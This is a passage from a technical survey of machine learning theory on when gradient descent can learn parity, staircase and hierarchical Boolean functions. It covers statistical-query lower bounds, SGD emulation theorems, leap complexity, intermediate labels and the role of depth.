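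For parities of 100 bits, with an error of one millionth of G and a billion training steps, the fraction of parities that ever influence the run is at most 10^9 × 10^12 / 2^100, or about one in a billion. Training produces the same final network for all the rest, and that network can't be accurate on many of them. A network that answers +1 or −1 and is right on 51% of inputs has a correlation of 0.02 with the target. The squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so it can reach this accuracy on at most 2,500 of the 2^100 parities.

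With 5 relevant bits out of 50 and an error of 1% of G, the same calculation is uninformative beyond about 200 steps. The obstacle grows with the number of candidates, and when the hidden subset is small, it slows learning but does not prevent it.

The argument also applies to learners that don't follow the gradient. Michael Kearns introduced a more general model in the 1990s, in which a learner may ask only for averages. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) defines a statistical query as a function h(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. The reply may be any number within τ of the true average of h over labelled examples. When y is +1 or −1, every such h has the form a(x) + y·b(x), so its average depends on the target only through the correlation between b and the target, and Bessel's inequality applies again. Kearns proved that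 no learner can identify parities from a polynomial number of such queries with a tolerance that shrinks only polynomially. In 1994 Avrim Blum and colleagues, including Kearns, used Fourier analysis to characterise what can be learned from statistical queries. Each gradient coordinate, suitably scaled, is a statistical query, so Kearns's bound covers gradient descent with approximate gradients, for any loss and any rule for choosing the next weights.

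Gradient descent can fail for reasons other than local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines its inputs by a trainable multilinear map (linear in each input separately). These networks can express every parity, so the bound for statistical queries applies to them. Yet for every target they can express, any local minimum whose weights are as small as possible for the function it computes is also a global minimum. Furman and colleagues verified this theorem with the proof checker Lean.

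Furman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to saddle points, which Jacot also expected to be the main obstacle. At an ordinary saddle, moving the weights a distance δ in the best direction lowers the loss by about δ². Around a half-learned parity of n bits, they find a saddle where the same move lowers the loss by at most on the order of δ^(n/2). With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, that is 10^−50. This result describes the geometry at one point, and they don't prove that training has to pass close to it.

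### Parity and cryptographic hardness

Gaussian elimination avoids this obstacle because it uses individual examples as exact equations. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9%. It also computes exact Bayesian predictions under a uniform prior over parities. The posterior is uniform over all subsets that solve the equations, and the parities of these subsets on a new input are either all equal or split evenly between 0 and 1. Bayesian prediction of parities therefore takes little computation, while learning them from approximate gradients is provably infeasible, so the guarantee for Bayesian learning of XOR doesn't apply to gradient descent.

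The shortcut fails when some labels are wrong. If 10% of them are, an equation obtained by adding 50 others is correct only about 50.0007% of the time. The data still determine the subset after roughly twice as many examples as with correct labels, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when the number of bits is large. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise and build encryption schemes on the assumption that it is hard.

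General small circuits are harder to learn, even with perfect labels, because they include pseudorandom functions, whose outputs should look random to anyone without a secret key. With a 128-bit key there are 2^128 candidate functions, so about 140 examples are enough to identify the right one. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over keys would have a total log loss of at most 128 bits, however many labels it predicted. If an efficient program could compute that learner's predictions, it would soon predict almost every label, which would distinguish the function from a random one. Computing the exact posterior is therefore infeasible if the pseudorandom function is secure. The same reasoning applies to any prior that gives every small circuit a reasonable share of the probability, including the circuit priors of the earlier sections.

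| Target | Examples that determine it | Efficient algorithm | Learning from approximate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parity of 1,000 bits, correct labels | about 1,010 | Gaussian elimination | provably fails |
| The same, with 10% wrong labels | about 2,000 | none known | provably fails |
| Pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key | about 140 | none, if the function is secure | fails, if the function is secure |

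The hardness result for pseudorandom functions assumes that secure ones exist, which is unproved and would imply that P differs from NP. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* prefers the parity result because it needs no unproved assumption and concerns a problem that a student could solve with a few hours of algebra. Parity is therefore the better example of a function that other efficient methods can learn but gradient descent cannot.

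### SGD can imitate other learners

The same post concludes that no new architecture can get round the parity problem, and it extends the claim to SGD and Adam. Two theorems contradict this for SGD. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that for any class of targets that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, some polynomial-size network learns the class when SGD trains it one example at a time, starting from weights that don't depend on the target. For parity, SGD in effect runs Gaussian elimination inside the network.

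This doesn't conflict with the gradient calculation, which concerns averages over all inputs. SGD uses the gradient on a few particular examples, and that gradient's deviation from the average contains information about them. The post treats the deviation as noise, but it is how a network built for the purpose receives the data.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to larger batches. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, and the designer makes the gradient of one weight equal the fraction of the batch whose first bit is 1. This fraction is a multiple of 1/100, so rounding an estimate that is off by less than 1/200 gives the exact count. The gradients of other weights can encode how many examples begin with any chosen string of bits.

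The network recovers a complete example by lengthening such a string. If several examples in the batch match the string, the network adds one more bit, choosing 0 or 1 in proportion to the number of matching examples with each value, and moves on to a new batch. If none match, it repeats the check on another batch. If exactly one matches, each count for a further bit is 0 or 1, so the network can read off the rest of the example and its label. With the constants in the proof, extracting 60 examples of a 50-bit parity takes about three million rounds, with a failure probability of at most 1%. The rest of the network can then run any algorithm the designer has built into it.

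What SGD can learn in principle therefore depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of each gradient coordinate. When b·ρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate every efficient learner. When b·ρ² is larger than a logarithmic factor, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. At a precision of 0.001, the first case covers batches of up to 124 examples, and the second covers batches of several million or more. Abbe and colleagues leave the range between them unresolved.

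These theorems rule out a proof that SGD fails on hidden parity for every network, because SGD does learn it on some networks. For targets that no known algorithm learns, a proof covering every network would imply that no efficient algorithm exists, which would settle P versus NP. Negative results about gradient descent therefore assume added noise, very large batches or a restricted network. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already pointed out that the small gradient variance doesn't by itself prove that SGD fails, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise considers the lower bounds cleanest for gradient descent on the full average loss with added Gaussian noise.

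### One fixed parity

The statistical query theorems apply to classes of targets, so they don't show that any single function is unlearnable. If the target is always the parity of all 50 bits, a "learner" that ignores its data and outputs this parity is always correct. Yet ordinary networks also fail to learn the full parity in practice, and the bound G²/M doesn't explain this failure because there is only one candidate target.

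The initial weights matter here. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) start each hidden weight at +1 or −1 at random. A hidden unit then adds up the products w_i·x_i, each +1 or −1. If k of the d products are −1, the sum is d − 2k, so the sum determines whether k is odd. The number of −1 inputs has the same parity as k if an even number of weights are −1, and the opposite parity otherwise. For example, with four inputs and weights 1, −1, 1, 1, a sum of 0 means that two products are −1. Since one weight is −1, an odd number of inputs must be −1.

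Every hidden unit therefore has a correlation with the target of order 1/√d, which is easily large enough to detect. One step of full gradient descent on the output weights gives perfect accuracy if the network has on the order of d² capped ReLU hidden units, or d⁴ ordinary ReLU units. This still holds when the initial weights are randomly changed by amounts up to order 1/d. With bell-curve weights, the count can no longer be read from the sum, and the researchers prove that noisy gradient descent with the same kind of network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. They leave open how much the ±1 weights can be changed before the advantage disappears.

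*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a similar failure for every fixed parity above a minimum size, in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian initial weights. The main step bounds the correlation between a parity and a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. For a parity of k bits, the mean square of this correlation over random weights is below 6·e^(−k/4), so for 100 bits the typical correlation is at most about one in 100,000. The training method adds Gaussian noise at every step. Because the gradient is tiny for almost all weights, the weights follow nearly the same path as a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach the rare settings where the gradient is large.

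This is a plausible mechanism for the failures seen in practice, but the theorem's constants are too weak to cover the experiments. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem applies to the full parity only when the input has at least about 2,200 bits, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training stall at about 30. The proof for these networks also uses the correlation loss, the negative of the average product of the output and the label. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir's proof covers only a single ReLU unit.

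### Plain SGD, transformers and Adam

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyses SGD without the artificial noise, using one random example per step, as engineers run it. Each input x consists of d numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the target is sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √d. This target is a continuous relative of parity, since both are periodic functions of a sum. Other efficient methods can learn it.

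The proof tracks the angle between u and the directions to which the network's first layer responds. In d dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d. While the cosine stays that small, the average gradient is exponentially small, so noise from individual examples dominates each update. This noise points in all directions about equally and doesn't turn the weights towards u. For a two-layer network with a fixed output layer, trained on the correlation loss with a learning rate of at most 1/d, the loss stays almost at its initial value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps.

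For d = 1,000, that is only 22,000 steps. The theorem holds with any exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3, and at 1/2 the number of steps would be about 5 × 10^13. But the theorem also needs d to exceed an unspecified threshold, so it describes how the number of steps grows with d and doesn't predict when a particular run will fail. It is useful because it covers unmodified SGD, for which statistical queries can be misleading. Barzilai and Shamir list several problems, such as estimating the mean of a random matrix, on which bounds from statistical queries are too pessimistic about SGD.

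Their general theorem also applies to deeper networks that begin with a linear layer, including transformers, as long as d is much larger than the width of that layer. It also requires that rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. They prove this condition for two-layer networks but have to assume it for deeper ones.

For hidden parity, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies the older kind of bound to transformers. When the number of relevant bits is a constant fraction of n, no iterative method that uses polynomially many samples and approximate gradient queries does noticeably better than chance, unless it also receives intermediate labels. Transformers can nonetheless compute parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer construction from 2022 that does so, though with design choices that ordinary gradient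 training can't use.

*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) claims that every differentiable model, including transformers, keeps a large error on the majority function after polynomially many gradient queries. This looks doubtful for uniformly random inputs. If the target is the majority vote of 25 hidden bits out of 50, each of those bits agrees with the vote 58% of the time, a correlation of 0.16, while the other bits have no correlation with it. One gradient step on a linear model that starts at zero therefore gives equal weight to the relevant bits and no weight to the others, so the sign of the model's output is exactly the majority. The argument that gradient descent cannot learn parity does not apply here, because majority correlates with its individual bits.

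Adam adjusts each weight's step using the recent average and typical size of its gradient. The bound for hidden parity allows every update rule, so it covers Adam if Adam receives only approximate gradients of the average loss. Rescaling a gradient enlarges the signal and the error together. With small batches, Adam has the same access to individual examples as SGD, but the theorem of Barzilai and Shamir covers only plain SGD. The closest result for small hidden subsets concerns sign-SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that sign-SGD learns a parity of k out of d bits in about log d steps, with batches of about d^(k−1) examples. For 5 bits out of 50, that is about 6 million examples per batch, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to the 2.1 million examples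 at which the signal in the gradient is as large as the sampling error.

### Symmetry as a natural restriction

SGD can learn a hidden parity on a network built to run Gaussian elimination, so a true limit on what gradient descent can learn has to exclude such networks but still cover the ones people use. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, propose symmetry as the criterion. In a fully connected network whose initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, no input is special, so if we shuffle the input bits the same way in every example, training gives the same result up to that shuffle. A network built to emulate another algorithm lacks this symmetry because its designer has given each weight a specific role.

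When training is symmetric, the correlation argument applies even if the target is a single known function. If symmetric training learns the parity of the first 25 of 50 bits, it must also learn the parity of every other set of 25 bits, and there are about 126 trillion such sets. The parity of all 50 bits does not belong to a similar class, because shuffling the inputs leaves it unchanged and changing the sign of an input at most reverses the answer. This is why the ±1 initial weights could succeed on it.

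Abbe and Boix-Adserà give an exact criterion for which functions noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks can weakly learn, meaning predict noticeably better than a constant guess. A function of d bits is weakly learnable if and only if it correlates noticeably with some parity that involves either a bounded number of bits or all but a bounded number. Two layers are enough to weakly learn any such function, so extra depth doesn't enlarge the class. The "if" direction allows a suitable choice of initial weights, such as ±1.

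They also show that SGD without added gradient noise can't learn a certain fixed function on a fully connected network, if learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers assume. The function is very easy to write down: it is the sum of all the inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. The labels have Gaussian noise. Gaussian initial weights are symmetric under changes of sign, so a network that learned this function would also learn every version in which an unknown set of inputs has its signs reversed. An efficient learner for all those versions would solve learning parity with noise.

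Symmetry under shuffles and sign changes can't fully determine what gradient descent can learn, because ±1 weights and bell-curve weights both have this symmetry but lead to opposite results on the full parity. Bell-curve weights are also symmetric under rotations, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the inputs to have the same symmetry, and rotating a list of bits generally produces values that aren't bits. The bounds also don't apply to further training of a pretrained network, because its starting weights aren't symmetric.

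Abbe and Sandon propose a criterion that would cover these cases. It uses the squared correlation between the target and the output of a random network with Gaussian weights, averaged over many draws of the weights. They conjecture that if this average is smaller than any inverse polynomial, neither gradient descent nor SGD can learn the target in polynomially many steps, even without noise. The conjecture is consistent with the failure of gradient descent to learn the full parity from Gaussian initial weights. It is also consistent with a more general theorem by Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, which shows that a small initial gradient signal implies failure, but only for noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss.

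Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for SGD on "an extremely broad class of architectures", and list identifying that class as an open problem. A proof would have to cover plain SGD with small batches and the squared loss, on networks of any fixed depth with standard random weights, and show that learning a hidden parity of half the bits takes more than polynomially many steps. A counterexample would be a network with independent, identically distributed initial weights that SGD trains to predict such parities in polynomial time. It would show that emulation doesn't require a specially designed network, and that symmetry doesn't set the boundary between what gradient descent can and cannot learn.

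## Functions that gradient descent learns in stages

A large hidden parity is hard for gradient descent to learn, partly because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve the predictions. Adding a few simpler terms to the target can remove this difficulty, and much of the theory of what gradient descent can learn starts from that observation.

### Climbing a staircase

Write the inputs as +1 and −1, and compare two targets that depend on the same three bits, hidden among d:

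x1·x2·x3 and x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

The first is a parity. The second is a staircase, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new bit.

Suppose a hidden unit computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is a smooth activation function and every weight has an initial size of about 1/√d. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent moves each weight w_i in proportion to the average of y·x_i·σ′(w·x + b), where y is the label and σ′ is the slope of σ.

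For the parity, y·x1 equals x2·x3 because x1² = 1. The update to w1 therefore depends on the correlation between σ′(w·x + b) and x2·x3. These two bits affect the unit only through the small weights w2 and w3, so the correlation is about w2·w3, or 1/d. For an irrelevant bit xj, y·xj is a product of four bits, so the correlation is about 1/d². Each training example adds a random error of order 1, and averaging over T examples reduces this error to about 1/√T. The error falls below 1/d, and the relevant weights become distinguishable from the others, only after about d² steps, or 10,000 steps for 100 bits.

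For the staircase, y·x1 contains the constant 1, so w1 receives an update that doesn't shrink as d grows. It takes about d steps for w1 to become large, because if the learning rate were much above 1/d, the random errors in all the other weights would add up to more than the signal. The slope σ′ then correlates strongly with x1, so the term x1·x2, whose effect on w2 was about 1/√d at the start, moves w2 quickly. Once w1 and w2 are both large, x1·x2·x3 moves w3 in the same way. The last term is the same parity as before, but the network learns it in about d steps.

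In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer residual network with 40 units per layer on 30-bit inputs. The network fit a ten-bit staircase function almost perfectly, learning its terms from shortest to longest. With the same settings, it made no progress on the ten-bit parity alone.

Gradient training can provably learn every target in which each product of two or more bits contains another of the target's products with exactly one bit fewer. The training time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and a bound on how large or small the coefficients can be. The proof uses an unusual network with squared activations and sparse random connections, trained one neuron at a time. But every connection in a layer follows the same random rule, so the result doesn't come from emulating some other algorithm.

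### Leap complexity

Many targets lack some of the steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the largest gap, which they call the leap. It is the largest number of new bits that any product in the target adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The parity x1·x2·x3 has leap 3 and the staircase has leap 1. For x3 + x1·x2·x3, starting with x3 leaves two new bits for the second term, so the leap is 2.

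Their main conjecture is about targets that depend on a fixed number of bits as d grows. It covers fully connected networks that start from weights with no preferred direction and are trained by SGD with a fresh example at every step. They conjecture that, ignoring logarithmic factors, such a network needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target of leap L ≥ 2 and about d steps if L is 1. For targets on six bits, this gives the following comparison with kernel methods, which can only reweight fixed features.

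| Target | Leap | Examples for a kernel method | Steps of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2·…·x6 | 6 | at least about d^6 | about d^5 |
| x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·…·x6 | 3 | at least about d^6 | about d² |
| x1 + x1·x2 + … + x1·x2·…·x6 | 1 | at least about d^6 | about d |

In one experiment on 100 bits, the target was the sum of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error fell in steps separated by long plateaus, each lasting roughly as long as the size of the next leap predicts. On a plateau the weights are near a saddle point, and they leave it when the network has learned the next group of bits.

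The proved results are narrower than the conjecture. They assume Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network whose first layer finishes training before the second starts, with an extra step that keeps the weights from growing too large. Under these conditions, about d^(D−1) steps are enough to learn a single product of D coordinates, and stopping much earlier leaves a narrow network unable to fit it. For sums of nested products in which each term adds at least two coordinates, the first layer provably finds the coordinates in order. An earlier proof covers leap-1 targets with ±1 inputs in very wide networks. Any learner limited to querying noisy correlations between the label and functions of the input needs at least on the order of d^L queries for ±1 inputs, but the proved lower bound for Gaussian inputs is only d^(L/2).

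The conjecture allows exceptions for special coefficients. The target x1 + x2 + x1·x3 − x2·x3 has leap 1, but w1 and w2 grow at the same rate, so the last two terms have equal and opposite effects on w3. Replacing x1 by 2·x1 makes w1 and w2 grow at different rates, so these effects no longer cancel.

### The information exponent and reused data

For Gaussian inputs, a related measure called the information exponent uses the degree of a polynomial instead of a count of coordinates. Let the label be g(z), where z = u·x is the component of the input along an unknown direction u. The first three non-constant Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree of a non-constant Hermite polynomial that correlates with g(z).

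When the cosine between a unit's weights and u is c, degree-k Hermite polynomials along the two directions have a correlation proportional to c^k. The gradient towards u is therefore proportional to c^(k−1). Since c starts at about 1/√d, the gradient starts at about d^(−(k−1)/2), just as for a parity of k bits. SGD with fresh examples then takes about d^(k−1) steps, or about d if k = 1. The function z³ correlates with z, so its exponent is 1 and learning it takes about 1,000 steps when d = 1,000. Subtracting 3z removes that correlation, which raises the exponent to 3 and the number of steps to about a million.

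This gap depends on SGD never using an example twice. The first step on an example changes the weights by an amount proportional to y·x. If SGD takes a second step on the same example, the input to the unit has shifted by about η·y·|x|², where η is the learning rate. Since |x|² is about d, a learning rate of 1/d makes this shift comparable to the label y. The second gradient therefore contains y², y³ and higher powers, which may correlate with z even if y does not. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero but the average of y³·z is 324.

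With reused batches, the relevant number is the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that some transformation of the label can produce. For z³ − 3z it is 1. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, cite earlier proofs that simple changes to SGD reduce the number of examples needed to the lower bound for statistical queries, which is close to the best possible. Transforming the label y doesn't help with a parity, because y is always +1 or −1 and any function of it therefore has the form a·y + b. Reusing data may still reduce the number of examples needed in other ways. In 2023 Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a learner that makes several passes over its data needs only about d^(L/2) examples for a target of leap L ≥ 2.

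### Small hidden parities in practice

These calculations predict that gradient descent can learn a parity if few enough bits are relevant. Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network configurations, from ordinary ReLU networks to a single neuron with a sine activation, with batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

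In most configurations, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. The evidence suggests that the networks were making progress during this plateau rather than searching at random, since the weights on the relevant bits were already growing. Runs that started from the same weights but used different data also took similar amounts of time. A random search over subsets is most likely to succeed right at the start, but in a million runs none of the networks succeeded unusually early.

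The first gradient shows where this progress comes from. In one example, a single ReLU unit has 31 inputs, every weight starts at 1, and the label is the parity of four hidden bits. With the correlation loss, the average gradient is about 0.0025 in size for each relevant weight and 0.0003 for each irrelevant one. Averaging over about 80,000 examples reduces the sampling error to about 0.0025. Barak and colleagues turned this calculation into a proof for ReLU networks with a particular ±1 initialisation, an even number k of relevant bits, and batches of about n^k examples, where n is the number of inputs. Training also succeeded in their experiments with other initial weights and even with one example per batch, so the proof covers only some of the cases they observed. For larger n, training time grew faster than the power law that fitted the small cases.

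Later work reduced the resources needed. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proved that sign-SGD, with batches of about d^(k−1) examples, can learn a k-bit parity using a number of neurons that depends only on k. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) found that wider networks and sparse initial weights reduce the number of examples needed. A wide network is more likely to contain a few neurons that start with useful weights, and those neurons learn from less data.

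Reusing the data also helps. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that trained repeatedly on about 300 examples learned the parity of three bits out of 20 with perfect test accuracy. There are 1,140 possible three-bit subsets, so about 17 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. The conjectured number of examples, d^(L/2), is about 90 here. The result is consistent with that conjecture, but it covers only one small problem, which isn't enough to confirm the exponent.

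### Labels for the intermediate steps

The lower bounds for large parities assume that the learner sees only the final answer. In a comment under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Vaintrob describes a version he calls XOR "with advice", in which the network has to output every XOR along a binary tree. For four bits, the three outputs are x1 XOR x2, x3 XOR x4, and the XOR of all four. For 16 bits there are 15 outputs. Vaintrob writes that kernel methods still provably need exponential time or exponentially many examples for this task, whereas ordinary training works in practice.

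Vaintrob, who is running the experiments with a collaborator, describes them informally and gives no accuracies or training times. For 8 bits, the first layer already learns something about the full parity. For 16 bits, the network clearly learns the 4-bit and 8-bit XORs in its early layers and then combines them. He calls this difference weird. He expects the behaviour to stabilise as the network gets wider, if the learning rate is suitable, and reports that this happens slowly.

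Leap complexity may explain why the extra outputs help. For four bits, the three outputs sum to the target x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x1·x2·x3·x4, which has leap 2, while x1·x2·x3·x4 alone has leap 4. The ladder for 16 bits also has leap 2, although the conjecture covers only a fixed number of relevant bits.

If the 16 bits are hidden among 1,000, there are about 4 × 10^34 possible subsets, and a learner with only the final label gets almost no hint until it has found the right one. In the ladder, each of the eight lowest labels depends on one pair of bits, and there are 499,500 possible pairs. Once the network has learned those labels, each label on the next level is the XOR of two of the eight new features, which leaves 28 candidates. The extra labels mainly save computation, since by the counting argument about 125 examples with only the final label already determine the subset.

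Proofs exist for similar settings. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) trains a model to write out intermediate parities before the final one. Each step is then an XOR of two earlier bits, a polynomial of degree two, and the number of gradient updates is polynomial in the input length. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity in a single gradient update. This requires teacher forcing, in which each step during training receives the correct earlier answers instead of the model's own. Learning is still efficient if the model uses its own answers, but it needs additional data to check the intermediate steps.

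*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) extends the idea from parities to circuits. In its setting, each example has many labels, and each label is a simple function of either the input or at most K simpler labels. The training data don't indicate which labels are simple or how they depend on one another. For fixed K, SGD that trains a residual network one layer at a time learns all the labels in polynomial time. The XOR ladder satisfies the conditions with K = 2.

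Training a layer changes only its outgoing weights, so each stage is a convex problem with no bad local minima. The first layer learns the simplest labels. Its outputs have the right signs but are too imprecise to serve as inputs for the next level. The next labels become learnable only after the proof adds more layers to make the error on the learned labels very small.

The bounds are far too large for practical use. For the 16-bit ladder, the formula gives more than 10^20 examples even without its hidden constants, but there are only 65,536 possible inputs. The class of functions is very broad, however. If every gate of a polynomial-size circuit supplies a label, the network learns the whole circuit, regardless of depth. This includes circuits for pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method should be able to learn from the final output alone.

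Daniely suggests that people supply such labels without intending to, because the internet contains descriptions of everything from edges and colours to cars. He supports this with a model in which a teacher labels each example with many random majority votes over the gates of an unknown circuit, and proves that enough of these labels make the circuit learnable. But the theorem requires every example to have all of the labels, and a typical photograph in a training set has only one.

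### Changing the training inputs

A teacher can also help by choosing the inputs. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 95% instead of 50%, so that its average is 0.9. Write each relevant bit as x_i = 0.9 + z_i, where z_i has mean zero. A ten-bit parity becomes

(0.9 + z_1)·(0.9 + z_2)·…·(0.9 + z_10),

and expanding this gives a term for every subset of the ten bits. On these inputs, the parity is a staircase with no missing steps. Each relevant bit has a covariance of about 0.07 with the label, each irrelevant bit has none, and a few thousand examples are enough to tell them apart among 1,000 bits.

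Once a network has identified the relevant bits, it still has to learn to compute their parity on uniformly distributed inputs, so the training distribution has to change. Cornacchia (2023), in *Fundamental Limits in Statistical Learning Problems*, proves that a curriculum of two or more such distributions lets gradient descent learn k-bit parities in time polynomial in d, with an exponent that doesn't grow with k. The same thesis describes a class of functions, the Hamming mixtures, for which no curriculum with a fixed number of such stages helps. *The subset parity learning problem* also argues informally that ordinary parity training lacks incremental pathways, which a richer set of examples could supply.

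### What depth adds

In the staircase, the easy terms are part of the label. A deep network can sometimes also find intermediate quantities that are not part of the label, and it then needs fewer examples than a shallow one. Dandi and colleagues give an example with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. The target function projects the input onto √d unknown directions, applies the same cubic polynomial to each projection, and adds the results to get a single number h. Its output is tanh(h), suitably scaled.

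A kernel method treats the target as a general polynomial, so it needs about d² examples to learn the quadratic part and d³ for the cubic part. A two-layer network can find the √d directions from about d^1.5 examples, because describing them takes roughly that many numbers. Within those √d dimensions, the same examples are enough for a cubic approximation, but the next correction takes about d³. A three-layer network can compute h in its second layer, which leaves only a function of one variable to fit, so it learns the whole target from about d^1.5 examples. With d = 10,000, that is a million examples, whereas a kernel method needs 100 million to learn just the quadratic part.

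The theorem for three layers assumes that the layers train one after another on fresh data, with a rescaled gradient step in the second layer. In simulations, ordinary training of all the layers together appeared to follow the same course. The theorem also requires that the output function have information exponent 1 and that the polynomial have information exponent 2. This condition fails if the label is instead the sign of h1·h2·h3, for three such intermediate numbers, which is the parity problem with computed features in place of input bits.

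*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) studies related targets in which both stages are polynomials. The number of examples a kernel method needs grows with the overall degree, while learning the first stage separately should take about d^(k+ε) examples, where k is the degree of the intermediate features and d^ε is their number. The guarantee is for a spectral method that learns one stage at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to gradient descent.

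*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for networks of any depth without intermediate labels. The data come from a simple grammar. The label is a symbol, and one of m rules rewrites it as s symbols. Rules of the same kind then rewrite each of those symbols, and after L levels the resulting string of s^L symbols is the input. No string of s symbols can come from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label.

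A deep convolutional network learns this task from about m^L examples, up to smaller factors. Earlier heuristic arguments and experiments suggest that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L), though nobody has proved that lower bound. With four rules per symbol (m = 4), symbols grouped in pairs (s = 2) and four levels (L = 4), these expressions equal 256 and about 4.3 billion.

The method relies on synonyms, which are strings that come from the same parent symbol. Replacing a string of input symbols with a synonym doesn't change the label probabilities. Each layer learns to predict the label from one short string. This prediction is poor, but it is the same for synonyms and different for other strings, so the layer's output identifies the parent symbol. The next layer can then treat these outputs as its input symbols. At the lowest level, predictions for strings that aren't synonyms differ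 by only about m^(−L/2), and measuring a difference that small takes about m^L examples.

The network's layout matches the grammar's tree, but the network has to learn the rules. The proof relies on small parts of the input carrying some information about the label. In a tree of XORs with uniformly random bits, small parts carry none, so a layer trained to predict the label from one pair of bits can't do better than chance.

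*Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) analyses trees of gates with independent inputs. If every gate is noticeably nonlinear, the correlation between the output and simple functions of the input shrinks exponentially with depth. For example, a tree of three-way majority votes on 81 bits has four levels, and each level halves the correlation with a single input, leaving 1/16. For a majority tree on n bits, the correlation is about n^(−0.63), which is small but still detectable from polynomially many examples. The output of an XOR gate is uncorrelated with either input, so the correlation with a single input is zero after one level.

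For these gates, they derive a super-polynomial lower bound for noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks. The bound for majority gates is only polynomial, so it doesn't rule out efficient learning. But if the labels of arbitrary examples may be wrong, even majority trees on a hidden subset of the inputs take super-polynomially many statistical queries to learn.

### The missing criterion

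A general theory would predict, from a circuit and a distribution of inputs, whether standard training finds the function the circuit computes. Existing results suggest several properties that might determine this, but each candidate has a known gap.

- A small leap. The sum of 50 separate bits and their joint parity has leap 1, because the single bits come first and the parity adds no new ones. The linear terms reveal which bits matter, but the network still has to fit a 50-bit parity. Abbe and colleagues point out that this last step may be hard, which is why their conjecture fixes the number of relevant bits.
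- A small number of statistical queries. Take a staircase on n hidden-order bits that has only its top half, from products of n/2 bits up to the product of all n. A query learner can start from the full product and remove one bit at a time, testing at most n possibilities at each step. In *The staircase property*, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on a network without a specially designed layout can't learn it.
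- Initial alignment, or correlation, between the target and a randomly initialised network. Cornacchia proves that noisy gradient descent from Gaussian weights needs it. But it isn't sufficient, because adding x1 to a large hidden parity creates alignment and leaves the parity as hard as before.
- A hierarchical circuit. The XOR tree is as hierarchical as the majority tree, and gradient descent can't learn it from evenly distributed inputs when the relevant bits are a large hidden subset.
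- Useful feedback for every layer. Ren and colleagues ask that the label correlate with the lower parts of the circuit, that the signal not lead those layers to overfit, and that the layers learn features that later ones can use. They present these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. Barak and colleagues trained a deep network that learned a parity almost perfectly when all its layers trained together, although training the layers one at a time never beat chance.
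- A label for every gate. This is enough for any small circuit, by Daniely's theorem, but it describes the supervision rather than the function. The theorem doesn't say how many labels can be missing before learning fails.

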